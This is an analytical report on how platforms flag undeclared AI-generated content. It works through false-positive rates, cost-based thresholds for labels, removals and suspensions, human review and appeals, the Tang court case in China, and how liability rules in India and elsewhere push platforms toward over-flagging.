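Sanctions for repeat offenders add to the problem. About a third of the creators with 200 human-made posts and a 1% risk of a wrong flag on each post would collect three or more wrong flags in the year. A platform that counted flags without considering how much someone posts would treat many of its busiest honest users as if they habitually concealed AI use.

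### When errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that a wrong flag on one post doesn't change the chance of a wrong flag on the next. The admissions essays allow a rough check. If GPTZero's errors on its loosest setting had been independent, about 5% to 8% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one wrong flag. Isley and colleagues found 4.7% to 6.8%, so wrong flags were somewhat concentrated among a few applicants, but independence was a fair approximation.

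Other evidence suggests that errors cluster more strongly. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that the seven detectors in the 2023 test on TOEFL essays had an average false-positive rate of 61%. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the 91 essays. All seven flagged 18. The same features of those essays misled every detector, and a person's vocabulary and sentence patterns carry over from one piece of writing to the next.

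Wrong flags can be concentrated on a few creators without changing the total. Suppose the average false-positive rate is still 1%, but the classifier misreads the style of one creator in fifty and wrongly flags 30% of their posts, compared with 0.4% of everyone else's. After 200 posts each, about 57% of creators would have at least one wrong flag, compared with 87% if everyone had the same 1% rate. The one in fifty would have about 60 each and account for 60% of all wrong flags.

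## Setting the cut-off, acting on flags and hearing appeals

For a creator who posts four times a week, 60 wrong flags a year are a nuisance if each one adds a label that takes a minute to remove. If three flags close the account, the creator will probably lose it within a month. The right cut-off therefore depends on the consequences of a flag as well as on the classifier.

### When a flag justifies action

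Suppose the evidence gives an upload a probability *q* of being AI-generated. If the platform acts, there is a chance of 1 − *q* that it harms someone who used no AI, at a cost C_false. If it leaves the upload alone, there is a chance of *q* that it lets undeclared AI content through, at a cost C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q) × C_false < q × C_miss

and solving for *q* gives the rule:

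act when q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the platform doesn't have to express them in money. If a wrong label costs 1 and a miss costs 2, the platform should label every upload with more than a 33% chance of being AI-generated. Among uploads right at that threshold, it wrongly labels two human-made items for each AI item it catches, which is a fair exchange because a miss is twice as bad. If the action is a ban and a wrongful ban costs 20, the threshold is 20/22, or 91%.

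The rule applies to each upload, but precision is an average over all flags, so the weakest flags are less likely to be right than the average. In the earlier example of 900 undeclared uploads, the looser cut-off flagged 80 AI items and 40 human-made ones, and the stricter cut-off flagged 60 and 16. The looser cut-off therefore flagged 20 AI items and 24 human-made ones that the stricter one did not. An upload in that group has a 45% chance of being AI-generated, although 67% of all the looser cut-off's flags are right. The table shows the total cost of each policy.

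| Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a miss | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 96 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 840 | 400 | 200 |

Labelling the borderline items is better when a miss does twice as much harm as a wrong label, but the stricter cut-off is better when the two errors do equal harm. If the platform bans people, both cut-offs do more harm than banning nobody.

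To apply the rule, the platform has to turn a classifier's score into a probability, and that depends on the base rate. Let *L* be the number of times more common a given score is among AI items than among human-made ones. The platform should act when

L > (C_false / C_miss) × (human-made items / AI items in the pool)

In the example of ten million uploads a day, if users declare 60% of AI uploads, the undeclared pool has ten human-made items for each AI item. A label then needs evidence that is five times as common among AI items as among human-made ones, and a ban needs evidence that is 100 times as common. If users declare 95%, the pool has 80 human-made items for each AI item, and the requirements rise to 40 and 800 times. As users declare more of their AI uploads, a score that once justified a label may no longer do so, even if the classifier and the costs of errors stay the same.

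For the same reason, a single cut-off for all subjects is a poor choice. With the AI shares that Kapwing counted on TikTok, the average flag on a children's video was 98% likely to be right, which is high enough to justify even a ban at these costs. The average flag on a fashion video was 30% likely to be right, which is too low to justify a label.

### A cut-off for each action

Platforms' responses to undeclared AI content range from a "suspected" label to account suspension. The table gives the hypothetical cost of using each action on human-made work, with the cost of a miss fixed at 2.

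| Action | Cost of using it wrongly | Act when the probability of AI exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspected AI" label | 0.5 | 20% |
| Plain AI label | 1 | 33% |
| Reduced distribution | 4 | 67% |
| Removal | 8 | 80% |
| Suspension of the account | 20 | 91% |

On these figures, a platform should label a post that has a 50% chance of being AI-generated, but not restrict it. A platform that switches from labelling posts to cutting their reach should raise its cut-off at the same time. Otherwise it will restrict posts with a 33% to 67% chance of being AI-generated, which it should only label.

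The table sets the thresholds for the milder actions too low, because it assumes that each action prevents all the harm of a miss. C_miss should count only the harm that the action prevents. If viewers overlook half the labels, a label prevents only 1 of the 2 units of harm, and its threshold rises from 33% to 50%. If a label prevents a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 67%.

Whether to label a post or take stronger action depends on how much extra harm the stronger action would prevent and cause. Suppose that a label prevents 1 unit of harm and removal prevents 2. Removing the post instead of labelling it then prevents one more unit of harm if the post is AI-generated, but does the creator seven more units of harm if it isn't. Removal is the better choice only if the probability that the post is AI-generated is above 7/8, or about 88%.

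Reports that platforms file with the EU suggest that they remove or demote synthetic media far more often than they label it. Platforms must state their reasons for restricting content, and the European Commission publishes these statements. Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements classified as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and only 1.4 million for labels. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases.

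These figures don't show that platforms remove content for being undeclared AI, because the category describes the type of content rather than the reason for the restriction. Many of the removals probably concern spam, fraud or nudity that happened to be synthetic. Platforms also may not report every label. Still, the figures show that an upload wrongly treated as synthetic could enter a moderation system that removes far more than it labels.

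### The harm from a wrong label

An AI label makes viewers trust a post less, whether or not the label is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on this. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label reduced trust in news headlines even if they were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. Two studies found that deepfake warnings made viewers more suspicious of genuine videos as well as fake ones, because viewers couldn't tell them apart. Rae found that people felt more negative about creators they believed had used AI.

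The measured effect of AI labels varies between studies. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of UK adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Some earlier experiments found no significant change in credibility or quality, partly because their samples were self-selected, according to the paper.

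The label's wording may also affect how much harm an error does. Epstein and colleagues found that people took "AI generated" to describe how content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone had intended to mislead them. Wrongly applying either of those two labels therefore implies that the creator was dishonest. A "suspected" label should do less harm, but the table's value of 0.5 for it is a guess.

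These experiments measure a viewer's reaction to a single post, but a wrong label can do a working creator wider harm. In August 2026, Business Insider reported on creators who avoid AI on principle and whose work was labelled as AI anyway on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack. They describe the label as a "scarlet letter", according to YPulse's summary of the report, *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). Some brands forbid AI in the content they commission, so a wrong label can also put a creator's contracts at risk, and with them a month's income.

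Musicians have similar complaints. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays a Digital Music News report that the detectors SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud have all flagged human-made songs. Some of these songs date from the 1980s, so those flags are clearly wrong. The report gives no error rates, but it shows that the errors fall mainly on particular genres. Electronic music is the worst affected, and drum machines, sequencers and processed vocals all seem to raise a track's AI score.

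Independent musicians also face harsher consequences, because some services that cater to them, including Bandcamp, ban AI-generated music. A song with a wrong label can still be played, but a wrong flag under a ban can take it off the service. Under the cost rule, a service that bans AI-generated music therefore needs far better evidence than one that labels it, yet Boisvert reports that many smaller record labels, platforms and distributors rely on automated detectors.

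Photographers and designers have mostly complained about AI labels on edited images. PetaPixel reported that in 2024 the photographer Peter Yan publicly asked the head of Instagram why a picture of Mount Fuji carried the "Made with AI" label. The 2026 complaints about Canva's background remover suggest that Instagram still had the problem. gen-ai.news describes the remover as a long-standing technique that doesn't use generative AI.

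The best-documented harm from wrongful suspensions comes from enforcement against child sexual exploitation. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes people whom Meta's automated systems wrongly accused of this offence. They lost photographs, business data and customers, and some feared a visit from the police. Meta admitted some mistakes but denied a widespread problem, and restored accounts after journalists intervened. A false accusation of hiding AI use is far less serious, but the user would still lose the account. Treating a wrongful suspension as 20 times as harmful as a wrong label may well understate the harm to someone who runs a business from the account.

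### What labels on AI content achieve

The case for a low cut-off depends on labels preventing harm, and the evidence for that is stronger for images than for text.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the events in them had really happened. Six of the images were real news photographs, and six were fakes that people had shared on social media. One group saw no labels, a second saw three of the six fakes labelled "AI-generated", and a third saw three labelled "Misleading". Labels modestly reduced belief in the labelled fakes, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and increased belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

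That side effect reduces the value of a regime that labels only some fakes. If a platform labels a share *s* of fakes, average belief in fakes falls only when

s × 0.27 > (1 − s) × 0.054

which requires *s* to be above one sixth. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes. At that share, the extra belief in unlabelled fakes cancels 40% of the benefit. The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many labels people see, although the experiment only tested labels on half the fakes. Some of the side effect is also welcome, because real photographs gain credibility too.

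Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people, varying whether the image was AI-generated or human-made and whether the claim beside it was true. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as a genuine photograph with an invented caption. AI detectors could not catch those posts, because they contain no AI-generated content.

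Labels also made people more reluctant to believe true claims paired with AI images. A correct label can therefore harm, for instance, a charity that illustrates accurate health advice with a generated picture. People seem to treat the label as a judgment about whether the claim is true, although it only describes how someone made the image.

For text, the benefit of labels is doubtful. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts with and without an AI disclosure. The disclosure made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible, the opposite of what a label is for. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) considered beforehand, as one possibility, that some readers might take AI as a sign of expertise.

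If a label on text prevents almost no harm, C_miss is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%. A platform could reasonably label images at a fairly low probability of AI generation, and label text only when it carries a mark or the user admits using AI. China's rules cover both text and images, so platforms there have less room to treat them differently.

The harm from a miss or a wrong label also varies with the subject. A missed fake of a flood can send people the wrong way, while a missed fake of a cat does very little. A wrong label is likewise much more harmful on genuine flood footage than on a genuine cat video. Sekwenz warns that calling real footage AI-generated can become a strategy of denial, and the rumours about Netanyahu's café video worked that way. If both errors do ten times as much harm, the cut-off stays the same. The greater harm in footage of wars, disasters and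 elections is therefore a reason to spend more on checking each flag rather than to change the cut-off.

### What human review costs

One remedy is to have a person check each flag before the platform acts. In the example of ten million uploads a day, the platform flags 720,000. Checking them at three minutes each would take 36,000 hours a day, which would require 4,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. To cover weekends and holidays, the platform would need to employ about 7,000.

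If a reviewer costs 20 dollars an hour, a three-minute review costs one dollar, and reviewing every flag costs about 260 million dollars a year. Since 80,000 of the flags each day are wrong, the platform pays nine dollars to find each wrong flag. If users declared 95% of AI uploads, the platform would have 160,000 flags to check each day, and 80,000 would still be wrong. It would need only 1,000 reviewers a day, and each wrong flag would cost two dollars to find. A higher declaration rate would therefore make human review more affordable but the flags less reliable.

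A review is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Without a review, the expected harm of a decision is the smaller of (1 − *q*) × C_false and *q* × C_miss, where *q* is the probability of AI. A reviewer who never makes mistakes would remove all of that harm. Suppose a wrong label does 1 unit of harm, a miss 2 and a wrong suspension 20, and a review costs the equivalent of 0.5. Reviewing a label is then worthwhile only when *q* is between 25% and 50%, but reviewing a suspension is worthwhile between 25% and 97.5%. A platform could therefore make most labelling decisions automatically, but should hardly ever suspend anyone without a human decision.

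Real reviewers make mistakes, and three minutes of looking at a file may not help much. In the listening test described earlier, people mistook 36% of real recordings for fakes. If trained reviewers did as badly, they would uphold nearly 29,000 of the 80,000 wrong flags each day. Reviewers do better when they can use evidence from outside the file, such as the creator's earlier posts, the original recording or a witness, but collecting it takes longer than three minutes.

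A larger AI model could do part of the checking. At the price that Desai and colleagues paid OpenAI, a model's second check of a 750-word text costs under three cents, compared with about a dollar for a person's. But different classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same files, so a second model will clear fewer wrong flags than its own error rate suggests, and its agreement with the first shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

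Platforms seem to be moving away from human review. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's push towards automated moderation was a "mess", while Meta maintained that its AI had been helpful.

### Tang v. a technology company

In one Chinese case, a platform acted on a weak flag that it couldn't explain. The main source is the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight cases on artificial intelligence published on 10 September. The court names neither the company nor the platform.

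A user called Tang posted an answer of a little over 200 Chinese characters, roughly a paragraph in English. It advised that a job would not earn the reader much money but could offer a new perspective, and that a long holiday was the best time to learn to drive. The platform decided that the answer contained unlabelled AI-generated content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform and lost.

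Tang then sued for breach of contract, saying no AI had been involved, and asked the court to order the platform to undo both sanctions and delete the record of the violation.

The court accepted much of the platform's position. Good faith requires users to label AI content truthfully, and the labelling rule the platform had announced was part of its agreement with users. The platform was therefore entitled to check posts for AI content and act on what it found.

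The dispute depended on who had the burden of proof. The court held that the user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, originals, source files or source data. But Tang had written the answer on the spot and had no drafts, so it would be unreasonable to demand them.

The platform controlled the detection tool and judged its results, so the court expected it to prove its finding or give a reasonable explanation. The platform produced the algorithm's official filing record, but the court could not establish that the record was related to the dispute. The platform did not explain how the tool had reached its result.

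Human review did not help the platform's case either. The reviewers looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, which practical advice about driving lessons would lack even if a person wrote it. The court found this standard neither scientific nor persuasive.

The court held that the platform had punished Tang without a factual basis and breached its contract. It ordered the platform to display the answer again and delete the record. The company appealed but later withdrew the appeal, so the judgment took effect.

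Under the judgment, a platform must give an explanation in proportion to its decision, but it can still use classifiers and doesn't have to publish its code. The cost rule suggests that a useful explanation would show how often posts of the same length and score had turned out to be AI-generated, and why that was enough to hide the post and silence its author. The platform would have struggled to show this for a text of 200 characters, because detectors do much better on long passages. A "suspected" label would have been easier to defend, though the case doesn't settle whether a wrong label alone would breach the contract.

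The ruling also helps some people who did use AI. Someone who copies a short answer from a chatbot can claim to have written it on the spot, and the platform will find it just as hard to prove otherwise. For short texts, the court has in effect made the platform bear the risk of uncertainty. That seems right when the sanction is severe, but it means that many short AI posts will stay up without a label.

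Tang's case has limited authority. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing*, typical cases like Tang's guide lower courts but don't bind them, and China's highest court had endorsed only two of the eight, not including Tang's. An American user might have less success than Tang. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a federal court in California held in Ryan v. X Corp. that X was immune from claims over a suspended account, even though X had allegedly used AI to select the account for suspension.

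### Appeals that also help the liar

Tang had to go to court over a paragraph, whereas YouTube lets creators remove an automatic label themselves unless the label is based on C2PA metadata or the use of YouTube's own AI tools. Creators who lie about using AI can also remove correct labels this way, and the harm depends on how many do.

In the earlier example, 640,000 of the 720,000 daily flags are correct. Suppose every flag leads to a label that the creator can remove. If all the wrongly flagged creators remove their labels and 30% of the correctly flagged creators do the same, no wrong labels remain, but 192,000 correct ones are also removed. The share of undeclared AI uploads with a label then falls from 80% to 56%.

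With a wrong label at 1 and a miss at 2, that is a bad trade. The platform saves 80,000 units of harm to creators and adds 384,000 units of harm from misses. Self-service removal pays only if

(share of flags that are wrong) × C_false > (share that are right) × r × C_miss

where *r* is the share of correctly flagged creators who remove the label. The limit on *r* depends on how good the flags are:

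| Precision of the flags | Largest share of correctly flagged creators who can remove the label before removal does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 89% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

This supports YouTube's distinction between AI labels that creators can remove and labels that are permanent. A C2PA record of full AI generation is probably right in well over 99% of cases, so a removal button would mostly help liars. Once most users declare their AI content, a classifier's flag may be right only half the time, and the button then does more good than harm unless at least half of the correctly flagged creators abuse it. YouTube's distinction should depend on measured precision, though, because a classifier with a very low false-positive rate could justify a permanent label too.

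Nobody outside YouTube knows how many correctly flagged creators remove their labels. Careless creators may be the majority, and they have little reason to remove them. YouTube's descriptions also differ on who gets the automatic label. The May announcement covers creators who don't specify whether they used AI, while the policy page covers anyone who doesn't disclose AI use. If the announcement is right, a creator can avoid the automatic label by answering No at the start, without ever needing the button.

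A platform can make the button less useful to liars by checking some of the removals. In the earlier example, a creator whose content keeps 60% of its value under a label gains 0.4 of a post's value by removing it. If the platform audits one removal in twenty, the penalty for a proven lie would have to be worth at least eight posts to deter lying. The example would produce 272,000 removals a day, and auditing 5% of them at ten minutes each would take about 280 reviewers, far fewer than checking every flag would take. A second No, given after the platform has told the creator what it found, is also better evidence of a lie than an unanswered question.

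An auditor still has to find out the truth, and creators differ in what evidence they can offer. A photographer may have the camera's raw file and a musician may have the recording project, but someone who types straight into a comment box has nothing to show. The musicians whose 1980s tracks set off detectors may have lost their tapes. A liar can also use AI to produce convincing drafts. If the platform treats a lack of evidence as proof of a lie, it will repeat the mistake in Tang's case.

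Meta lets users request a review, which makes lying harder but takes time. If a wrongly restricted post loses 80% of its audience before a reviewer restores it, the appeal reduces the harm only from 4 to 3.2, and the threshold for restricting posts falls only from 67% to 62%. If a faster review limits the loss to 10%, the harm falls to 0.4 and the threshold to 17%. Fast reviews therefore let a platform restrict more AI content without treating creators any worse, provided that wrongly restricted creators appeal.

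Many wrongly flagged creators won't appeal. Suppose that half of them do, along with one in ten of the correctly flagged creators. The platform would receive 104,000 appeals a day, of which 38% would deserve to succeed. At ten minutes each, the appeals would need about 2,170 reviewers, roughly half as many as a three-minute check of every flag. The other 40,000 wrong flags would stand unchallenged. Some of those creators would not have noticed the flag, and others would not know how to contest it. Sekwenz argues that platforms should tell users which elements they identified as AI-generated and what the consequences are, and let users supply context. For example, a photographer who learns that the flag concerns the sky can explain how it came to look that way.

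The platform should also use successful appeals to identify accounts the classifier misjudges. For the one creator in fifty whose style it misreads, the classifier flags 30% of human-made posts and, say, 80% of AI-generated ones. A flag on that person's work is only 2.7 times as likely if the post is AI-generated, compared with 80 times for the average user. If the pool has ten human-made items for each AI-generated one, the flag has a 21% chance of being right, which is too low even for a plain label. After several successful appeals, the platform should stop acting on the classifier alone for that account and rely on marks in the file or reports from viewers. Someone could win a few appeals with genuine work to get this treatment and then post fakes, but that takes effort, and a fake with a readable mark would still get a label.

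## Assigning liability for missed content

When Instagram wrongly restricts a photographer's picture as AI-generated, the photographer loses an audience but Instagram loses almost nothing. If the law holds the platform liable for AI content it misses, only those misses become expensive for it. The platform's preferred cut-off for flagging content can then be far from the one that suits everyone else.

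### How liability moves the cut-off

A platform that counted only its own losses would follow the same cost rule with different numbers:

flag when q > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

As before, *q* is the probability that an upload is AI-generated. The platform's own loss is c_false from a wrong flag and c_miss from a miss. These losses are measured on the earlier scale, where a wrong label does 1 unit of harm to society and a miss does 2.

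| Arrangement | Miss costs the platform | Wrong flag costs the platform | Platform flags above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bears society's full costs | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| No liability, slight loss of viewers' trust | 0.05 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Small penalty for a miss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Penalty equal to the harm of a miss | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Heavy liability for a miss | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

Under heavy liability, the platform gains by flagging anything with more than a 1% chance of being AI-generated. Near that cut-off, it wrongly flags about 100 people for each AI item it catches. Even a penalty equal to the harm of a miss (fourth row) lowers the cut-off to 5%, because the platform then bears the full harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a wrong flag.

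A 1% cut-off is so low that the classifier hardly matters. In the example of ten million uploads a day, with users declaring 60% of their AI content, 9.1% of undeclared uploads are AI-generated. An undeclared upload is therefore well above the cut-off before the classifier scores it. The platform would clear only uploads whose score is at least ten times as common among human-made items as among AI-generated ones.

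The smaller example, with 100 AI items and 800 human-made ones left undeclared, shows how this affects total costs. The table adds a hypothetical, very loose cut-off that catches 98% of the AI items and flags half of the human-made ones.

| Policy | AI items missed | Human-made items flagged | Cost to a platform under heavy liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cut-off | 40 | 16 | 402 | 96 |
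| Looser cut-off | 20 | 40 | 204 | 80 |
| Very loose cut-off | 2 | 400 | 60 | 404 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 800 | 80 | 800 |

The platform does best with the very loose cut-off, which costs society five times as much as the looser one.

Several assumptions produce this result, and changing any of them weakens it:

- The platform pays 10 for every miss, on average. This could be a penalty of 1,000 that a regulator imposes on one miss in a hundred. If regulators rarely notice misses, the figure is much lower.
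- The platform pays for a miss even if it made every reasonable effort.
- A flag removes the liability completely.
- Wrongly flagged creators neither leave nor sue, and advertisers don't mind. A platform that labelled half of its human-made uploads as AI would surely lose some users, so c_false would rise as wrong flags piled up.

The last assumption is weakest at the extreme. It is much safer when a platform is choosing between wrongly flagging 5% and 2%, a difference few outsiders would notice.

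### Collateral censorship

Lawyers described this problem long before AI labels existed. Balkin (1999), in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments*, uses the term "collateral censorship" for cases where the government threatens to hold one private party liable for another's speech, and that party silences the speaker to protect itself. Newspapers can also be held liable for what their reporters write, but a newspaper chooses the story, can check it and profits from it. A distributor carrying the work of millions of strangers is much less able to judge it.

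Felix Wu, a law professor unconnected with the Wu whose model of declaration appeared earlier, explains why this differs from the ordinary chilling effect of law in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011). An intermediary gains less from a given piece of speech than its author does, so under the same legal risk the author might publish and the intermediary would not. The gap between 0.1 and 1 in the wrong-flag column above represents this difference in stakes. Because the problem comes from that difference, a law can reduce it by raising the platform's stake or lowering the creator's.

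The argument is weaker for labels than for removals, because a labelled post stays visible. It still has some force, since viewers trust labelled posts less and a platform may demote or remove posts it has flagged.

### The case for some liability

The best argument for liability is in the second row of the first table. With no liability, the platform flags content only above 67%, because it has little to lose from a miss. The model of declaration described earlier also predicts that some platforms profit from hidden AI content.

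Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2021) examines when it helps to hold a platform liable for harm caused by the firms it connects with users. If harmed users can recover their losses from the firms, lawsuits against the firms keep harmful ones away and platform liability is unnecessary. If the firms have too little money to pay, platform liability gives the platform a reason to raise its price, which drives harmful firms out, and to pay to find and remove them. The best level of liability may be partial, and it depends on whether the victims are the firms' customers or bystanders and on how much competition the platform faces.

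Uploaders who hide AI use resemble the firms that can't pay damages, because many are anonymous, abroad or not worth suing. The viewers they deceive are often bystanders. But Hua and Spier study harm to users, while the most important harm here is to honest creators whom the platform mistakes for liars.

Kraakman's test in *Gatekeepers* (1986) is whether a third party can reliably prevent the misconduct and whether the law can induce it to do so at a reasonable cost. A platform that reads a C2PA record passes, but one that relies on a classifier that catches a quarter of the circulating fakes does not. Holding that platform liable for the fakes it misses won't immediately improve the technology.

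The ratio of a platform's cost per miss to its cost per wrong flag determines its cut-off, while the size of those costs determines how much it will spend on better checks. Suppose a new classifier would catch 90 of the 100 AI items and wrongly flag only 16 human-made ones, reducing society's cost from 80 to 36. A platform that pays 0.2 per miss and 0.1 per wrong flag has the right cut-off, but it would save only 4.4 by switching, a tenth of the social gain, so it may not switch. A platform that pays 10 per miss and 0.1 per wrong flag has a strong incentive to reduce misses, but it can do so by loosening the cut-off on its existing classifier. Getting both the effort and the cut-off right requires raising the cost of wrong flags along with the cost of misses.

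### How large the risk is in India

Indian law sets no specific penalty for missing a piece of AI-generated content, but losing safe harbour is a serious threat to platforms. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) notes that this loss can bring fines under the Information Technology Act and possible criminal liability.

This could produce the figure of 10 if, for example, keeping safe harbour is worth 10 million units to the platform and each missed item raises the chance of losing it by one in a million. The expected loss per missed item is then 10 units. Nobody knows the real figures, but a platform with several hundred million Indian users would value safe harbour very highly, so even a tiny increase in the chance of losing it matters.

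The scope of the threat is also uncertain. Two Indian lawyers, Narula and Bajaj (2026), report in *Regulating synthetically generated information* the ministry's clarification that the rules apply to a platform as a whole, not to each post. They fear that platforms will therefore censor ambiguous content in advance. Their fear is justified if a few failures can strip protection from everything the platform hosts. But the clarification could mean that officials will judge the system as a whole, and then one missed video in a million would hardly count.

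It is also unclear which misses expose a platform to liability. The draft proviso covered synthetic content "in contravention of these rules", which would include a harmless AI clip without a label. Freshfields and Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* both describe the final provision as covering *unlawful* synthetic content. If they are right, a platform would face almost no liability for missing a label on a synthetic sunset but a lot for missing a deepfake of a politician, which is a much better arrangement.

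Labelling may not be enough for the second kind of content, because platforms must block some deceptive depictions of people and events and remain exposed to liability if they only label them. Suppose that a platform loses 0.3 by removing a post, 0.1 by labelling it, and a further 10 if it leaves a prohibited post up. To minimise its expected loss, it should remove any flagged post with more than a 2% chance of being prohibited. Satire, re-enactments and political parody would often exceed that threshold.

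### Three hours to decide

India's three-hour limit for obeying removal orders covers disputes about whether a video named in an order is synthetic or unlawful, and the platform has to resolve them before it can hear from the creator. The limit doesn't apply to ordinary classifier flags.

The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the deadlines leave little room for context or legal assessment and may encourage platforms to remove too much content as a precaution. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, said the deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review", according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

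In India, for example, Meta restricted two AI-generated videos posted by the opposition Congress party that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* reports that Meta acted on notices from the Delhi police, although the videos broke none of its own standards, and warned that ignoring such orders could jeopardise its safe harbour. Meta had no doubt that AI had made the videos, but it gave way to the police on whether they were lawful, which no classifier can determine.

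### When ignorance is protection

India's proviso penalises a platform only if it acts *knowingly*. If courts apply that word strictly, the platform faces no penalty for an accidental miss, and the 1% cut-off no longer applies. The platform would instead flag content that a court could otherwise find it knew about, so its cut-off would be the lowest score that a court treats as knowledge.

Courts could set a very high bar for "knowingly". Under a neighbouring rule, as MeitY explains it, a platform gains "actual knowledge" of unlawful content through a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer. If "knowingly" meant the same here, no classifier score would count as knowledge. The October 2025 draft, which WITNESS (2025) quotes in its submission to the ministry, suggested a lower bar. It applied where a platform "becomes aware, or it is otherwise established" that it acted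 knowingly. Internal logs of classifier scores that the platform ignored could establish this.

A well-known defect of knowledge-based liability is that a platform can avoid knowledge by not checking. In the earlier example of 900 undeclared uploads, a platform that runs the looser cut-off has 120 suspicious items on record and must deal with every one. A platform that runs no classifier has none on record, so it can plead ignorance of all 100 AI items and also saves the cost of the classifier.

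In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, as a distributor. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. This left the more careful company more exposed to liability, and Congress responded in 1996 with section 230, which protects platforms whether or not they moderate. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the same problem more narrowly, by providing that a platform doesn't lose its immunity solely because it carries out voluntary good-faith investigations.

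India's duty to verify declarations requires platforms to run some check, but a platform could still install a weak classifier and set it to flag very little. Without a published standard for adequate verification, the rule gives platforms conflicting incentives. They have reason to score everything to avoid being found careless, but also to keep few scores to avoid being found to have known about undeclared AI content. Which risk matters more to them probably depends on what the ministry asks to see.

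### Objections and the ministry's answer

In November 2025, WITNESS asked the ministry to withdraw or restructure automated verification. It argued that detection tools are prone to false positives and can't tell harmless uses of AI from deceptive ones, and that the verification duty risks mass surveillance and the over-removal of lawful content. WITNESS instead proposed duties on the companies that make and deploy AI tools, with platforms only preserving and displaying provenance signals. Platforms would not be liable if a file arrived without a signal because its maker had never attached one.

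WITNESS also wanted the clause that protects platforms when they take content down to cover only good-faith removals. It wanted this protection paired, where feasible, with notice to the user, an appeal and publication of the number of takedowns.

The ministry accepted some of the criticism. It narrowed the definition of synthetic content and dropped a requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of an image, according to Freshfields. Fewer uploads need a label under the narrower definition, so an error-prone system can do less harm.

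MeitY took the opposite approach to removals. The final protection expressly covers automated tools, which MeitY says "encourages intermediaries to proactively act against unlawful SGI" (the rules' abbreviation for synthetic content) without fear for their safe harbour. The ministry has a point, because a platform that feared losing immunity by moderating would face Prodigy's dilemma. But the clause lowers a platform's c_false in the cost rule, which was already very low, and the final rules attach no notice or appeal requirement to the clause.

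CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complains that the final rules contain substantial obligations that were not in the draft put out for consultation, which dealt mainly with synthetic content. When the ministry proposed further amendments, the digital rights group SFLC.in objected that platforms facing open-ended liability would "rationally prioritise risk avoidance" and remove lawful speech, especially criticism of the government (SFLC.in's *Concerns with the IT Rules (Second Draft Amendments), 2026*).

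Narula and Bajaj concede that the rules encourage over-removal but still defend them. They argue that critics overlook India's scam epidemic, including "digital arrest" frauds, in which criminals use synthetic media to pose as officials. This implies that a miss does far more than 2 units of harm, which is probably true for that kind of content. The argument justifies a low cut-off for videos that ask people for money, but has little bearing on ordinary videos such as holiday clips.

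### What copyright takedown shows

Copyright law has the longest record of assigning liability for missed content. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform keeps its immunity for users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. A platform can therefore face ruinous damages if it ignores a valid notice, but it loses little by acting on a bad one.

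Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample of about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million in a public archive, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work supposedly infringed, and another 28% were of questionable validity, for example because the use might have been fair. The sample doesn't measure how many bad requests Google accepted, so it is better evidence of the pressure on a platform than of what the platform wrongly removed.

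Tests with planted complaints come closer to measuring the platform's response. In *The Multatuli Project* (2004), Nas put a nineteenth-century Dutch text, long out of copyright, on sites run by ten internet providers and then complained about it under an invented name. Seven of the ten took it down. In *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011), Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven intermediaries, and six removed more than they needed to. Both samples are tiny, and India's Supreme Court has since ruled that platforms need not act on private complaints alone. Still, these are direct observations of companies removing lawful material because checking it wasn't worth the effort.

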